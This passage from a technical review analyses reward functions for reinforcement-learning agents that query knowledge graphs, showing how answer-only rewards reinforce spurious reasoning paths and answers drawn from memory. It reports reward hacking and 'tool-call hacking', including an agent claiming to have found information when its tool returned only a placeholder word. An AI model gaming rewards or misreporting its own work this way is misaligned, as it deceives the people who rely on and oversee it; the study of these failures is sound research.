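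Guo and colleagues want to avoid unnecessary retrieval because searching a graph is slow. But under the formula, a search is unnecessary whenever the model answers correctly without it. This encourages the model to answer from memory without checking the graph, even when the answer would be wrong as soon as the graph changed.

### Rewarding the search itself

Graph-R1's reward pushes the other way. A step is well-formed if it contains reasoning followed by either a query or an answer. Each such step earns 0.5, up to a total of 1, and the full reward is

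R = −1 + R_format + F1, with F1 counted only if R_format = 1.

A rollout ends with its first answer, so a model must make at least one query before answering to get the full format score. A model that immediately gives the right answer from memory has only one well-formed step and scores −0.5, which is lower than the 0 it would get for making a query and then answering wrongly. This gives the model a strong incentive to search.

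However, the reward does not depend on what the model searches for. A query about the weather in Lisbon followed by a lucky guess of "Portuguese" earns the full score of 1, the same as a careful search for Ana's brother. The introduction to *Graph-R1* describes a reward that combines "generation quality, retrieval relevance, and structural reliability of graph paths", but the formula has no term for relevance or for paths. Any answer that overlaps with the label receives positive reward as long as a well-formed query comes first, although the paper's appendix claims that only grounded answers do.

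KG-Hopper adds up four rewards:

R = min(0.5n, 0.8) + R_format + R_reason + R_answer.

n is the number of searches, so the first search adds 0.5 to the reward, the second adds 0.3, and later ones add nothing. Correct format adds another 0.5. A language model with 70 billion parameters scores the whole reasoning trace between 0 and 1. A smaller model checks the answer against the label and gives 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise.

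The cap stops the model from searching endlessly to collect reward, but the first two searches earn reward regardless of what they return. Searching for Ana twice earns as much as searching for Ana and then for Rui. A correct answer earns only 1 of a possible 3.3 points. If the reasoning scores are equal, a wrong answer after two searches scores 0.3 more than a right answer without a search, because answering without searching loses the format reward as well as the search reward.

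Only the reasoning score could distinguish the path through Rui from the shortcut. A judge given "Ana is Portuguese, so the answer is Portuguese" may detect that the question was about her brother. But Wang and Yu ask it for a general opinion on whether the reasoning is sound, without giving it a reference path. They also allow the model to fall back on its own knowledge when the graph lacks a fact, so the judge has to assess from the text of the trace whether a fallback was justified. A fluent account built on an invented triple might well pass.

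Wang and Yu also describe a version for questions without labelled answers, in which a larger language model judges whether an answer is correct from what it learned in training. This rewards the trained model for agreeing with the larger model, even where the graph contradicts the larger model.

*KARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a curiosity-driven bonus to train agents to explore knowledge graphs and databases. Such bonuses usually reward a model for reaching something new, which helps if it tends to stop searching too soon. But a bonus based on novelty alone doesn't discourage aimless searching, because it would reward looking up Ana's birthplace, school and employer even if those facts were irrelevant to the question.

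### Rewarding the right evidence

GTA-RAG rewards a model for retrieving specific documents. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly answered that Castle Hill, in Virginia, is near Monticello, but it had retrieved documents about an Australian high school and other places in Australia. A reward for correct answers would have reinforced this rollout.

Rewarding the evidence requires questions whose correct documents are known, so the method generates its own. It takes a random walk between documents in the graph, then has a language model write a question that requires every document on the walk, along with an answer and a search for each step. It runs each search and discards the question if any search doesn't return its intended document. This left 2,000 questions, of which 1,899 need two documents.

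In the first stage of training, each search earns 0.25 for every new target document it returns, or −0.10 if it returns none. The answer then earns

- −1 if it is wrong
- +1 if it is right but some target documents are missing
- +2 if it is right and the model has retrieved all of them.

Suppose that Ana and Rui each have a page, that Ana's page names Rui as her brother, and that both pages are targets. A model that follows the path through Rui finds both pages and earns 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 = 2.5. A model that answers with Ana's own nationality from her page earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, as does one that finds her page, ignores it and guesses correctly. A model that finds the same page but answers wrongly earns −0.75. In a group of these four, the advantages are +1.23 for the correct path, +0.16 each for the shortcut and the guess, and −1.56 for the wrong answer. Under the answer reward alone, the first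 three received equal rewards, and with KG-R1's retrieval term the shortcut still tied with the correct path.

This works only if the model has to follow the chain to find Rui's page. PageRank spreads relevance from Ana to connected documents, so the first search might return both pages. The shortcut would then earn the same 2.5 as the correct path, since the reward depends on what the model retrieved, whether or not the model used it. The reward also penalises a search that finds equally good evidence in a document outside the sampled path.

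The check applies only during the first 20 training steps. The next 40 steps use ordinary HotpotQA questions and reward only exact match, to adapt the model to human-written questions. *GTA-RAG* describes this second stage as preserving the search behavior learned in the first, but the second stage's reward has no term for that behavior.

Chang and colleagues go further with GRAIL and supervise each action. They argue that a reward at the end of a long search is too sparse to guide its early steps. To get training data, they had GPT-4 explore the graphs and kept the explorations that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the shortest successful exploration for each question and used a proprietary language model to label its steps. The process reward comes from these labels, though the paper gives no formula for it. They added the length filter after process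 rewards on the unfiltered explorations made the model worse, which they attribute to noise in the data.

Short explorations contain fewer pointless steps, but preferring them can also favor a shortcut. Reaching Ana's nationality takes one exploration, while reaching Rui's takes two. If GPT-4 had produced both, the filter could choose the shortcut, and the process reward would then reinforce each step of the spurious path. The formal rule also requires the two explorations to end in equivalent states, which would rule out the shortcut if a state includes the retrieved triples. But Chang and colleagues describe the rule more loosely, as keeping the shortest route to the same answer. The risk is probably small when a question contains the word "brother", since GPT-4 would rarely ignore it. The risk is larger for relations that are easier to confuse, such as the tracks an artist recorded and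 the songs he wrote.

The table compares the seven systems. The dashes for KARL mark details that its abstract does not specify.

| System | Action | Answer reward | Process reward | What is checked about the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-R1 | Query a hypergraph in free text, or answer | F1, if the format score is full | 0.5 per well-formed step, up to 1 | Nothing |
| RouteRAG | Query passages, graph or both in free text, or answer | Exact match | Stage 2: bonus for less retrieval time, if the answer is right | Nothing |
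| GRAIL | Explore an entity, choose relations, or finish | Right answers select the training data | Labels for each step from a language model | Steps, using the shortest successful explorations |
| KG-Hopper | Name an entity to search, or answer | 1 if a language model accepts the answer | Up to 0.8 for searches, 0.5 for format, up to 1 for reasoning | A language model's opinion of the reasoning |
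| GTA-RAG | Query graph and passages in free text, or answer | Stage 1: −1, +1 or +2; stage 2: exact match | Stage 1: +0.25 per new target document, −0.10 for a search that finds none | Stage 1: whether the target documents were retrieved |
| KARL | Explore graphs and databases over several turns | – | Curiosity bonus | – |
| Temp-R1 | Plan, search, filter, rank, or answer | 1 or 0 | None | Nothing |

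## Right answers reached by the wrong path

An answer reward gives the same score to every path that reaches the right answer, including the wrong ones. Researchers ran into this problem years before they trained language models to query graphs, when they built small agents that walked through a graph one relation at a time.

### Agents that walked through a graph

In *DeepPath*, Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017) were the first to use reinforcement learning to find relation paths in a knowledge graph. Their agent was given pairs of entities connected by a relation such as "nationality" and looked for other paths between them. Those paths could then help fill gaps in the graph, such as missing nationalities. The agent received +1 for reaching the second entity and −1 for failing to reach it, with a bonus for short paths and a penalty for paths similar to those it had already found.

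The agent used about 20 paths per relation, compared with 137 for an older method based on random walks, and it ranked candidate answers better overall. Xiong and colleagues conclude that it had picked the most reliable evidence. Some of its paths make sense, such as one that infers a person's nationality from the country where they were born. Others only correlate with the answer. One predicts an athlete's team by going from the athlete to their sport and then to any team that plays it. Another predicts a person's birthplace from the birthplaces of others who attended the same university.

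*Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called MINERVA. Unlike DeepPath's agent, which was given the entity it had to reach, MINERVA received only a starting entity and a relation, as in (Toronto, located in, ?). It walked a fixed number of steps, with the option of staying where it was. It earned 1 if it ended on the right entity and 0 otherwise, which is the simplest form of answer reward. The paper presents the resulting paths as an "interpretable provenance" for the agent's predictions.

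*Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) describes two faults in this reward. Because graphs are incomplete, an agent can reach a correct answer that the training graph doesn't list and earn nothing for it. It can also earn the full reward by a spurious path, which reaches the correct answer through facts that have nothing to do with the question. In the paper's example, an agent looking for Barack Obama's birthplace goes from Obama to John McCain by "endorsed by", from McCain to the United States by "live in", and from there to the correct answer, Hawaii, because it is located in the United States.

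Lin and colleagues say that spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, so an agent tends to find them first and then explores more and more in their direction.

### How a common shortcut pulls ahead

The mathematics of a simple policy shows how this happens. Suppose that for the question about Ana's brother, a policy takes the reference path through Rui with probability 0.2, the shortcut through Ana's own nationality with probability 0.6, and a path to a wrong answer with probability 0.2. It stores a number θ for each option and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). The average reward is r̄ = Σ p_j r_j, and differentiating it gives the update to each option:

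∂r̄ / ∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − r̄).

With an answer reward, r̄ is 0.8.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Update | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.197 |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 1 | +0.12 | 0.641 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.162 |

The last column assumes a step size of 1. As in the earlier group of 16 rollouts, the shortcut gains three times as much as the reference path because the policy takes it three times as often. Every attempt that follows the reference path earns the full reward, but the path still becomes slightly less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the shortcut's grows faster. If training continues in small steps until the probability of the wrong answer falls to 1%, the shortcut has a probability of about 90% and the reference path about 9%.

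This result depends on the policy's starting probabilities. If the policy had started with a probability of 0.6 on the reference path, the same formula would have favoured that path. A language model trained on text containing the word "brother" may well start there. The small agents of 2017 could not, because they had to learn from scratch what each relation was useful for.

Lin and colleagues addressed this with action dropout, which randomly hides some of the available relations while the agent explores. When dropout hides the shortcut, the policy above samples the reference path and the wrong answer equally often. With the average reward of those samples as the baseline, the update is +0.25 for the reference path and zero for the shortcut. When dropout hides the reference path instead, the update is +0.19 for the shortcut and zero for the reference path. If dropout hides both equally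 often, the rarer path therefore gains more. This keeps the agent from favoring a shortcut only because it found the shortcut first, but it doesn't identify which path is right.

For correct answers missing from the graph, they used reward shaping:

R = R_b + (1 − R_b) · f.

R_b is the usual reward of 1 or 0, and f is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the final entity is a correct answer. An unlisted but plausible answer therefore earns partial credit. Because f depends on the final entity and not on the path the agent took, shaping cannot distinguish between two paths that end at the same entity.

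The remedies worked well by the usual measure, mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. On a Freebase graph, MINERVA scored 29.3 out of 100 and the new agent scored 40.7. On that graph's development questions, removing action dropout lowered the new agent's score from 38.2 to 31.0, and removing reward shaping lowered it to 35.1. Shaping lowered the score on one of the five graphs, WN18RR, from 45.7 to 43.8. Lin and colleagues suspect that shaping's estimates on that graph were mostly noise.

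These scores measure answers, so they don't show how many spurious paths remained. In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) had people judge the paths and found that more than 60% were unreasonable. One model correctly gave the actor Chuck Connors's manner of death as natural causes, but its path relied on places of birth and death. That path usually gives the right answer because many people are born and die in Los Angeles and most deaths are natural, even though the city where people are born or die has no bearing on how they die.

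Lv and colleagues built a benchmark in which ten annotators rated each sampled path as reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. By this standard, a question can have several good paths. The best of the path-finding models, most of which used reinforcement learning, scored 51.7% below the benchmark's upper bound. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such paths explain the models' predictions.

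Systems that write formal queries have the same problem. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) calls it spurious reasoning when a query returns the correct answer but has the wrong meaning. One remedy it surveys is to store high-reward queries and train the model towards them, so that early training is less random. This helps if the first successful query is right, but it also preserves a shortcut if the model finds one first. That may be why one of the surveyed methods also rewards new queries.

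### Learning a reward for the path

The direct remedy is to reward the model for following the reference path, but then someone must annotate that path for every training question. KG-Hopper instead uses a large language model to judge the paths, which is slow and costly. Gao and colleagues try to use only the labelled answers to work out which paths are good.

In the Reward on Path system, a language model with 8 billion parameters writes out a whole relation path, such as "sibling, then nationality". A program follows the path through the graph, and GPT-4o answers the question from the entities the program returns. The path reward comes from a separate model with only half a million trainable parameters, which reads the question and the relation names and gives the path a score s.

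To train this small model, they search outwards from each question's entities, up to two hops for WebQSP and three for CWQ. They keep every path that reaches a labelled answer, plus a random sample of paths that don't. A simpler method would label every answer-reaching path as correct. Gao and colleagues instead put all the paths that reach the same answer into one bag and require only that the bag as a whole score well. With σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the bag's prediction is

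ŷ = Σ ω_i σ(s_i), where ω_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j),

and the loss is −log ŷ. The weights ω favour the paths with the highest scores, so one good path is enough. Suppose the path through Rui scores 2 and the shortcut scores −2. Their individual predictions are 0.88 and 0.12, but the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the bag's prediction is 0.87 and the loss is only 0.14. If the shortcut counted as a correct path in its own right, its low score would add a loss of 2.13.

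A second term penalises each path for returning entities that are not labelled answers. The share of such entities is the path's impurity,

ξ = 1 − (number of labelled answers it returns) / (number of entities it returns),

and the penalty is −ξ log(1 − σ(s)), averaged over all the candidate paths. If Ana were both Portuguese and French, the shortcut would return two nationalities for a question whose only answer is "Portuguese". Its impurity would be 0.5, while the path through Rui would have an impurity of zero.

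If Ana is only Portuguese, both paths have zero impurity and are in the same bag, so the labels for this question don't distinguish them. Like the softmax policy, the bag objective also tends to favor the path that already scores higher. If one path scores 0.5 and the other −0.5, the loss pushes the first up about fifteen times as hard as the second, whichever one is right. Training therefore favors the right path only if something else has already given it the higher score.

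Gao and colleagues rely on other training questions to discourage this shortcut. The same small model scores every question, and whenever a brother and sister have different nationalities, following "nationality" alone returns a wrong entity and is penalized. Because the model's input includes the question, the model can learn that this path is a poor one when the question mentions a brother. When they removed the question from the input, the system's F1 fell from 81.9 to 62.6 on WebQSP and from 62.8 to 46.8 on CWQ.

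A direct test of the reward used a sample of 200 training questions from each dataset, all with more than one path to the answer, and measured how often each scoring method ranked the annotated reference path first. The results are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method of scoring paths | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the entities the path returns | 71.3 | 22.2 |
| Similarity between question and path | 56.9 | 29.3 |
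| Same small model, every answer-reaching path labelled correct | 55.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 88.6 | 56.5 |
| Learned path reward | 90.2 | 71.8 |

The first row shows that even someone who knew all the labelled answers and chose the path that matched them best would miss the reference path on more than three quarters of these CWQ questions. This is probably partly because many CWQ questions add requirements that a single relation path cannot express. The reference path then returns extra entities, and an unrelated path may match the answer more closely. Impurity also penalises the reference path for these extra entities, so the learned reward must do well on CWQ despite that penalty.

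The third and last rows use the same small model and the same candidate paths, so the difference between them comes from the training objective. All these questions came from the training set, so memorisation might have helped, but the learned reward does almost as well on development questions, at 88.3% and 70.3%.

One CWQ question asks which language people would speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. At least five paths reach the answer. The shortest goes from the newspaper to the language it is written in, and another goes from the region to films about it and then to the films' language. An earlier method that used GPT-4o to choose among the paths picked the shortest. The learned reward favored the path from the newspaper to its region and then to the languages spoken there.

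### Training the path generator

Gao and colleagues use the learned reward twice. They begin with distillation, a form of imitation in which the generator learns to produce each answer-reaching path with a probability that depends on its score. Then they apply GRPO to paths that the generator writes itself, eight per question, with the reward

u = σ(s) if the path reaches a labelled answer, and 0 otherwise.

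In the softmax example, the reference path would now get a reward of 0.88, the shortcut 0.12 and the wrong answer 0. The average is 0.248, and the updates become +0.126, −0.077 and −0.050, so training makes the shortcut less likely. This works only if the reference path's reward is well above the shortcut's. If the learned reward were 0.9 for the reference path and 0.7 for the shortcut, both would get an update of +0.06, because the shortcut's higher frequency would exactly offset its lower reward.

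They also trained versions of the generator with parts of this procedure removed or replaced. The scores are F1 for the final answers.

| Training of the generator | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with a plain answer reward | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with answer F1 as the reward | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with the learned reward | 81.9 | 62.8 |
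| Imitation of all answer-reaching paths equally, then GRPO with a plain answer reward | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| GRPO with the learned reward, without distillation | 44.9 | 37.2 |

Once the generator had learned from well-chosen paths, it did not improve under reinforcement learning with a plain answer reward, which is 1 if the path reaches any labelled answer. The softmax calculation would suggest this result, since such a reward can reduce the number of wrong answers but does not favour one successful path over another. Using answer F1 as the reward did not help either, and lowered the CWQ score by about a point.

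The learned reward added only 1.1 and 1.3 points. Over three runs, the full system's F1 on WebQSP had a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. Choosing the right paths to imitate seems to matter more. When training continues with a plain answer reward, starting from the distilled generator instead of equal imitation adds 2.8 points on WebQSP and 1.5 on CWQ. Without any imitation, GRPO does badly even with the learned reward, probably because the generator rarely writes a valid chain of Freebase relations by chance.

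All of these scores measure the answers. Gao and colleagues don't report how often each version of the generator produced the reference path, so spurious paths are only an inferred reason why the plain answer reward didn't help.

### Is the annotated path the right standard?

For the full system, the paper reports that the first path matches the reference path on 83.1% of WebQSP questions and 68.6% of CWQ questions, compared with 72.0% and 54.4% for the best earlier system in its comparison. How meaningful these figures are depends on whether the reference path is the only good one, and one of the paper's examples suggests that it is not.

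The question is "Who were Demeter's siblings?", and the labelled answer is Zeus. The full system follows Freebase's sibling relations and finds Zeus. A version trained without the learned reward writes two paths. The first goes up to Demeter's parents and down to their children, and returns Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. A person's siblings are their parents' other children, and in Greek mythology all five are Demeter's siblings, so this path expresses the question well and gives a better answer than the label. Gao and colleagues nevertheless call it spurious, and its impurity is 0.8 because four of the five entities are missing from the labelled answers. A good path is rejected here because of the first fault that Lin and colleagues described, in which a correct answer is scored as wrong because the graph is incomplete.

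The version without the learned reward failed on this question for a different reason. Its second path stopped one relation too early, at two internal Freebase codes, and GPT-4o answered with those codes instead of the gods' names.

A mismatch with the reference path is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. Some of the CWQ questions where selecting by answer F1 gives a different path may have two good paths. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, because in the human ratings by Lv and colleagues, several paths per question could count as good, and most paths still failed. The ablation compares only answers, so it doesn't depend on the annotated paths.

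Better paths also improve answers in other systems. Gao and colleagues retrained the path generator from *Reasoning on Graphs* on the paths their reward ranked highest, without changing the model's design, and its F1 rose from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP and from 53.6 to 57.7 on CWQ. But a system can answer better than another while ranking the reference path first less often. In their comparison, RPO-RAG ranks the reference path first on 46.6% of WebQSP questions and reaches an F1 of 79.5, while GCR ranks it first on 72.0% and reaches 69.8. The two systems differ in other ways too, including the model that writes the answer, and RPO-RAG has the reference path somewhere among its candidates on 82.8% of questions.

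A harder objection is that some shortcuts almost never fail. If nearly all the siblings in the training questions share a nationality, the shortcut rarely returns a wrong entity, so the impurity penalty rarely applies. The small model then has little evidence except the wording of the question and of the relations. This wording helps when the question says "brother" and the relation is called "sibling", but it helps less when relation names are nearly synonymous, like the two that WebQSP's annotators had to tell apart for Justin Bieber's songs. In such cases, a path reward learned from answers is limited by the same lack of information as the answer reward.

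### Rewards for mentioning the path

If a program generates each question from a path in the graph, the reference path is known from the start. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, extracted a graph of about 20,000 triples from a neuroscience textbook and had a language model turn paths through it into multiple-choice questions. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer the questions. The model reasons from memory without querying the graph, which is used only to produce the questions and the reward.

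A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with a deduction for excessive length. A correct answer also earns a path reward,

R_path = min( (0.8 · coverage + 0.3 · h) · ρ, 0.8 ).

Coverage is the share of the path's concepts that appear in the model's reasoning, h is 1 if at least two of them appear, and ρ reduces the reward for repetitive text. The model gets no path reward for listing relevant terms if its answer is wrong.

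This gate addresses a weakness in an earlier version of the reward. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained models on medical questions with a reward of +0.1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and up to +1.5 for overlap with the path, whether or not the answer was correct. A wrong answer that mentioned the whole path could therefore earn +0.5, more than the +0.1 for a correct answer that mentioned none of it.

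Even with the gate, the overlap isn't a good measure of reasoning. Stephen and Jha's reinforcement learning used two-hop questions, whose paths contain three entities. If each entity counts as one concept, mentioning two of the three gives 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.83, which is already above the cap. For the question about Ana's brother, "Ana is Portuguese, so the answer is Portuguese" would get full marks because it mentions both ends of the path. It leaves out Rui, the only entity that separates the correct path from the shortcut. Reward on Path instead scores an exact sequence of relations that a program then follows, although it has to estimate which sequence is right.

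Stephen and Jha cap the path reward at 0.8 so that correctness remains the stronger signal. This works in a group that contains a wrong answer. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and if all four rollouts are correct, only the overlap (and any length penalty) distinguishes them. If three earn 1.8 and the fourth earns 1.4, the three each get an advantage of +0.577 and the fourth gets −1.732, the same as if its answer had been wrong.

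Stephen and Jha's detailed example also illustrates the gap between mentioning and reasoning. They describe the model's reasoning as moving from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, in line with the path in the graph. But the printed reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. It goes from the mice's trouble with fine movements to eliminating the other three options. The answer is correct, and the reasoning is sensible for an exam, but it doesn't follow the path. Stephen and Jha leave a systematic comparison of reasoning and paths to future work.

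On questions of three to five hops, the model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3% after supervised training and to 89.5% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the last 2.2 points largely to the path reward. But no version was trained with the correctness reward alone, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced the gain.

Kansal and Jha made this comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions. The model scored 70.9% after supervised training alone. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.5% with only the correctness reward, 79.3% with only the path reward, and 82.2% with both. These results suggest that the path reward adds about 2.7 points when combined with the correctness reward.

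Another of their results makes this figure doubtful. When they combined the path reward with a more ordinary correctness reward, +1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy fell to 68.0%, below the model without any reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha attribute the difference to the value of penalising wrong answers. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers matters, and that gap is 1.1 with the penalty and 1.0 without it. Used alone, the two correctness rewards each gave about 79.5% accuracy. Such a small change in the reward can hardly explain a difference of 14 points. The training may have been unstable, and a gain of 2.7 points could easily be part of the same variation.

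## Answers from the model's memory instead of the graph

An agent can also query the graph, find nothing that answers the question, and answer from the model's memory. Unlike an agent that follows a spurious path, it doesn't base its answer on anything it found in the graph. If the answer is right, a reward that depends only on the final answer gives this attempt the same score as a careful search.

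### A lower bound from KG-R1's own scores

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports Hits@1 and a retrieval rate for the trained agent. The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which a labelled answer appears anywhere among the entities the server returned. On CWQ, Hits@1 is 65.31 and the retrieval rate is 52.14. The agent answered more questions correctly than it retrieved answers for, so some of its correct answers must have come from somewhere other than the returned entities.

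Let C be the share of questions answered correctly and R the share for which the agent retrieved a correct answer. Even if the agent got every question in the second group right, those would account for only R of its successes, so

share answered correctly without retrieving a correct answer ≥ C − R.

| Version | Dataset | Hits@1 | Retrieval rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KG-R1 | WebQSP | 82.75 | 77.51 | 5.2 |
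| Full KG-R1 | CWQ | 65.31 | 52.14 | 13.2 |
| No retrieval reward | WebQSP | 78.72 | 65.35 | 13.4 |
| No retrieval reward | CWQ | 62.63 | 45.01 | 17.6 |

The full system gave at least about a fifth of its correct answers on CWQ, and 6% of those on WebQSP, without having retrieved an answer. The true shares are probably higher. If the agent answered correctly on 90% of the CWQ questions for which it retrieved an answer, those questions would contribute 46.9 points to its score, and the other 18.4 points would come from questions for which it retrieved none.

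The last two rows show the effect of removing KG-R1's reward for retrieving a labelled answer. The retrieval rate fell by 12.2 points on WebQSP and 7.1 on CWQ, but Hits@1 fell by only 4.0 and 2.7 points, so the agent still gave most of the answers it no longer retrieved. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the retrieval reward's benefit.

The bound holds only if both scores match entities in the same way. The KG-R1 paper describes normalising predicted answers before scoring them, but doesn't mention normalisation in its definition of the retrieval rate. If "Washington D.C." counted as a match for "Washington, D.C." in an answer but not in a retrieved fact, part of the gap would come from the difference in matching. That difference would not easily explain why the gap on WebQSP more than doubles without the retrieval reward, since the same matching presumably applies to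 both versions.

When the agent gives an answer it never retrieved, it may have partly inferred it from facts it did retrieve. For example, it might find Rui, look up his birthplace and infer that he is Portuguese. The turn limit makes such inferences more likely on CWQ, where some questions need three or more hops and the agent can run out of turns before it reaches the answer. Each question's part of the graph normally contained the answer, because the team built it around the labelled answers.

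### How much the model could remember

The KG-R1 team asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without a graph. It answered 21.4% of WebQSP and 16.6% of CWQ correctly, as judged by a language model. KG-R1 uses a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which probably knows less. Recall could easily account for the 5.2 points on WebQSP, but 13.2 points on CWQ would be a lot for the smaller model to get from memory, at least before training.

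Training may have improved the model's recall of facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without search or written reasoning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.4% to 34.1%.

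The models learned few new facts from training. When Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from a model before training, the right one was usually among them, and training made it the most likely answer. Questions whose answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on these alone produced about 83% of the gain. This is consistent with GRPO, which gives a correct rollout more weight the rarer it is.

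So an answer reward can strengthen recall by itself, and an agent that answers correctly from memory during graph training receives the same kind of reinforcement. How far this happened in KG-R1 is unknown. The models in *Beyond Reasoning* had no external source to consult, and their gains were marginal when the reward required an exact match with the label, which is closer to how KG-R1 scores answers. Training also did not help on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the models could rarely answer before training. Asking the trained KG-R1 agent the same questions without its graph would help show how much training strengthened its recall, but the paper reports no such test.

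### Tool-call hacking

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call one form of this behavior tool-call hacking. The agent earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They expect such an agent to settle on a narrow set of tools and to take the same next step even when a tool's output is changed.

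To measure the first symptom, they use the normalised entropy of the agent's tool calls,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K,

where p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. They tracked it in DeepResearcher, an agent trained to search the web with only format and answer rewards, and found that it fell during training. When they retrained this agent with additional sources, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. That leaves 2.2% for everything else, including a knowledge graph.

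The extra sources did not improve its accuracy either. When a language model judged the answers, its score fell on five of seven question sets and rose on two, and the average fell from 61.8 to 60.2. On two sets of biomedical questions, Ma and colleagues also gave the original agent a tool unrelated to the task. Its scores fell from 38.9 to 31.8 and from 42.1 to 37.6.

These results are better evidence of poor tool choice than of tool-call hacking as the paper defines it. An agent that only searches the web may still read the results carefully. And if its answers did not depend on what its tools returned, an irrelevant tool could hardly lower its score by seven points, except by using up its turns.

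A more direct test replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step. This resembles the fabricated retrieval seen in KG-R1, except that DeepResearcher did receive a response. Ma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent, but they show only one step from one attempt and don't report how often it happened.

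Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ConvMem*, describe a single similar case in an agent trained by reinforcement learning to read long documents. The agent had to choose between two filmmakers, Lev Yilmaz and Pamela B. Green. It answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the dataset's label but not the text it had been given. Zhang and colleagues call the label a typing error and the answer a hallucination from memory. But "Levni" may be the filmmaker's full first name, in which case the agent remembered it correctly.

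### Rewarding the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, tries to make the agent's use of evidence visible and then reward it. The agent has four kinds of tool: web search, a web page reader, a local document collection and a knowledge graph. It gets facts from the graph only through a separate system, which fetches those within one hop and summarises them in ordinary language.

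Every item a tool returns has a unique ID. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the response helped and, if so, which IDs it is relying on. The step earns a citation reward of +1 if the statement is in the correct format, the cited IDs exist, and the agent cites at least one ID if it says the response helped and none if it says it didn't. Otherwise the step earns −1. The rollout's citation reward is the average over these steps, or 0 if the agent answers without calling a tool.

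A model could earn this reward by citing IDs at random, so the next reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. The training program picks one correctly formed step and changes the tool's response. If the agent had said "yes", the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If it had said "no", the program replaces one item with invented text that looks relevant to the question. The reward is

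R_pt = s · (q′ − q),

where q is the probability of "yes" with the real response, q′ is the probability with the altered one, and s is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. Suppose the agent cites a document about Rui and says "yes" with probability 0.9. If that falls to 0.2 when the document is about volcanoes instead, the reward is −(0.2 − 0.9) = 0.7. An agent that says "yes" whatever it reads gets 0.

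The third reward concerns the answer, and it changes during training:

R_a = α · R_support + (1 − α) · R_correct.

R_support is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the cited evidence supports the answer. R_correct measures how well the answer matches the label. The weight is α = σ(κ(τ − c̄)), where σ is the sigmoid function, c̄ is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, α is 0.95 when c̄ is 0.2 and 0.05 when c̄ is 0.8. This weighting is meant to let an agent that rarely answers correctly still learn from whether its answers have support. The final reward is the mean of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

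This schedule removes most of the incentive to support answers with evidence once the agent does well. Suppose an agent searches, declares every result unhelpful and then correctly answers "Portuguese" from memory. Its declarations are well-formed, so it gets the full citation reward of 1. It might also earn 0.6 from the perturbation test, because it would change its "no" to "yes" if relevant text appeared. R_support is presumably 0, since it cites no evidence. Early in training, with α at 0.95, its total is (1 + 0.6 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.55. An agent with the same first two scores and a fully supported correct answer would get 0.87. Late in training, with α at 0.05, the totals are 0.85 and 0.87. The agent answering from memory could close that gap with a perturbation score just 0.05 higher.

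Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way after first training it to imitate examples written by GPT-5. It averaged 67.4 across the seven question sets, as judged by a language model, compared with 41.9 after imitation alone and 60.2 for the version of DeepResearcher with extra sources. On the biomedical questions, the irrelevant tool lowered its scores by only 1.7 and 0.4 points. Training without the support reward was unstable and often collapsed. Testing two steps per rollout gave better results than testing one.

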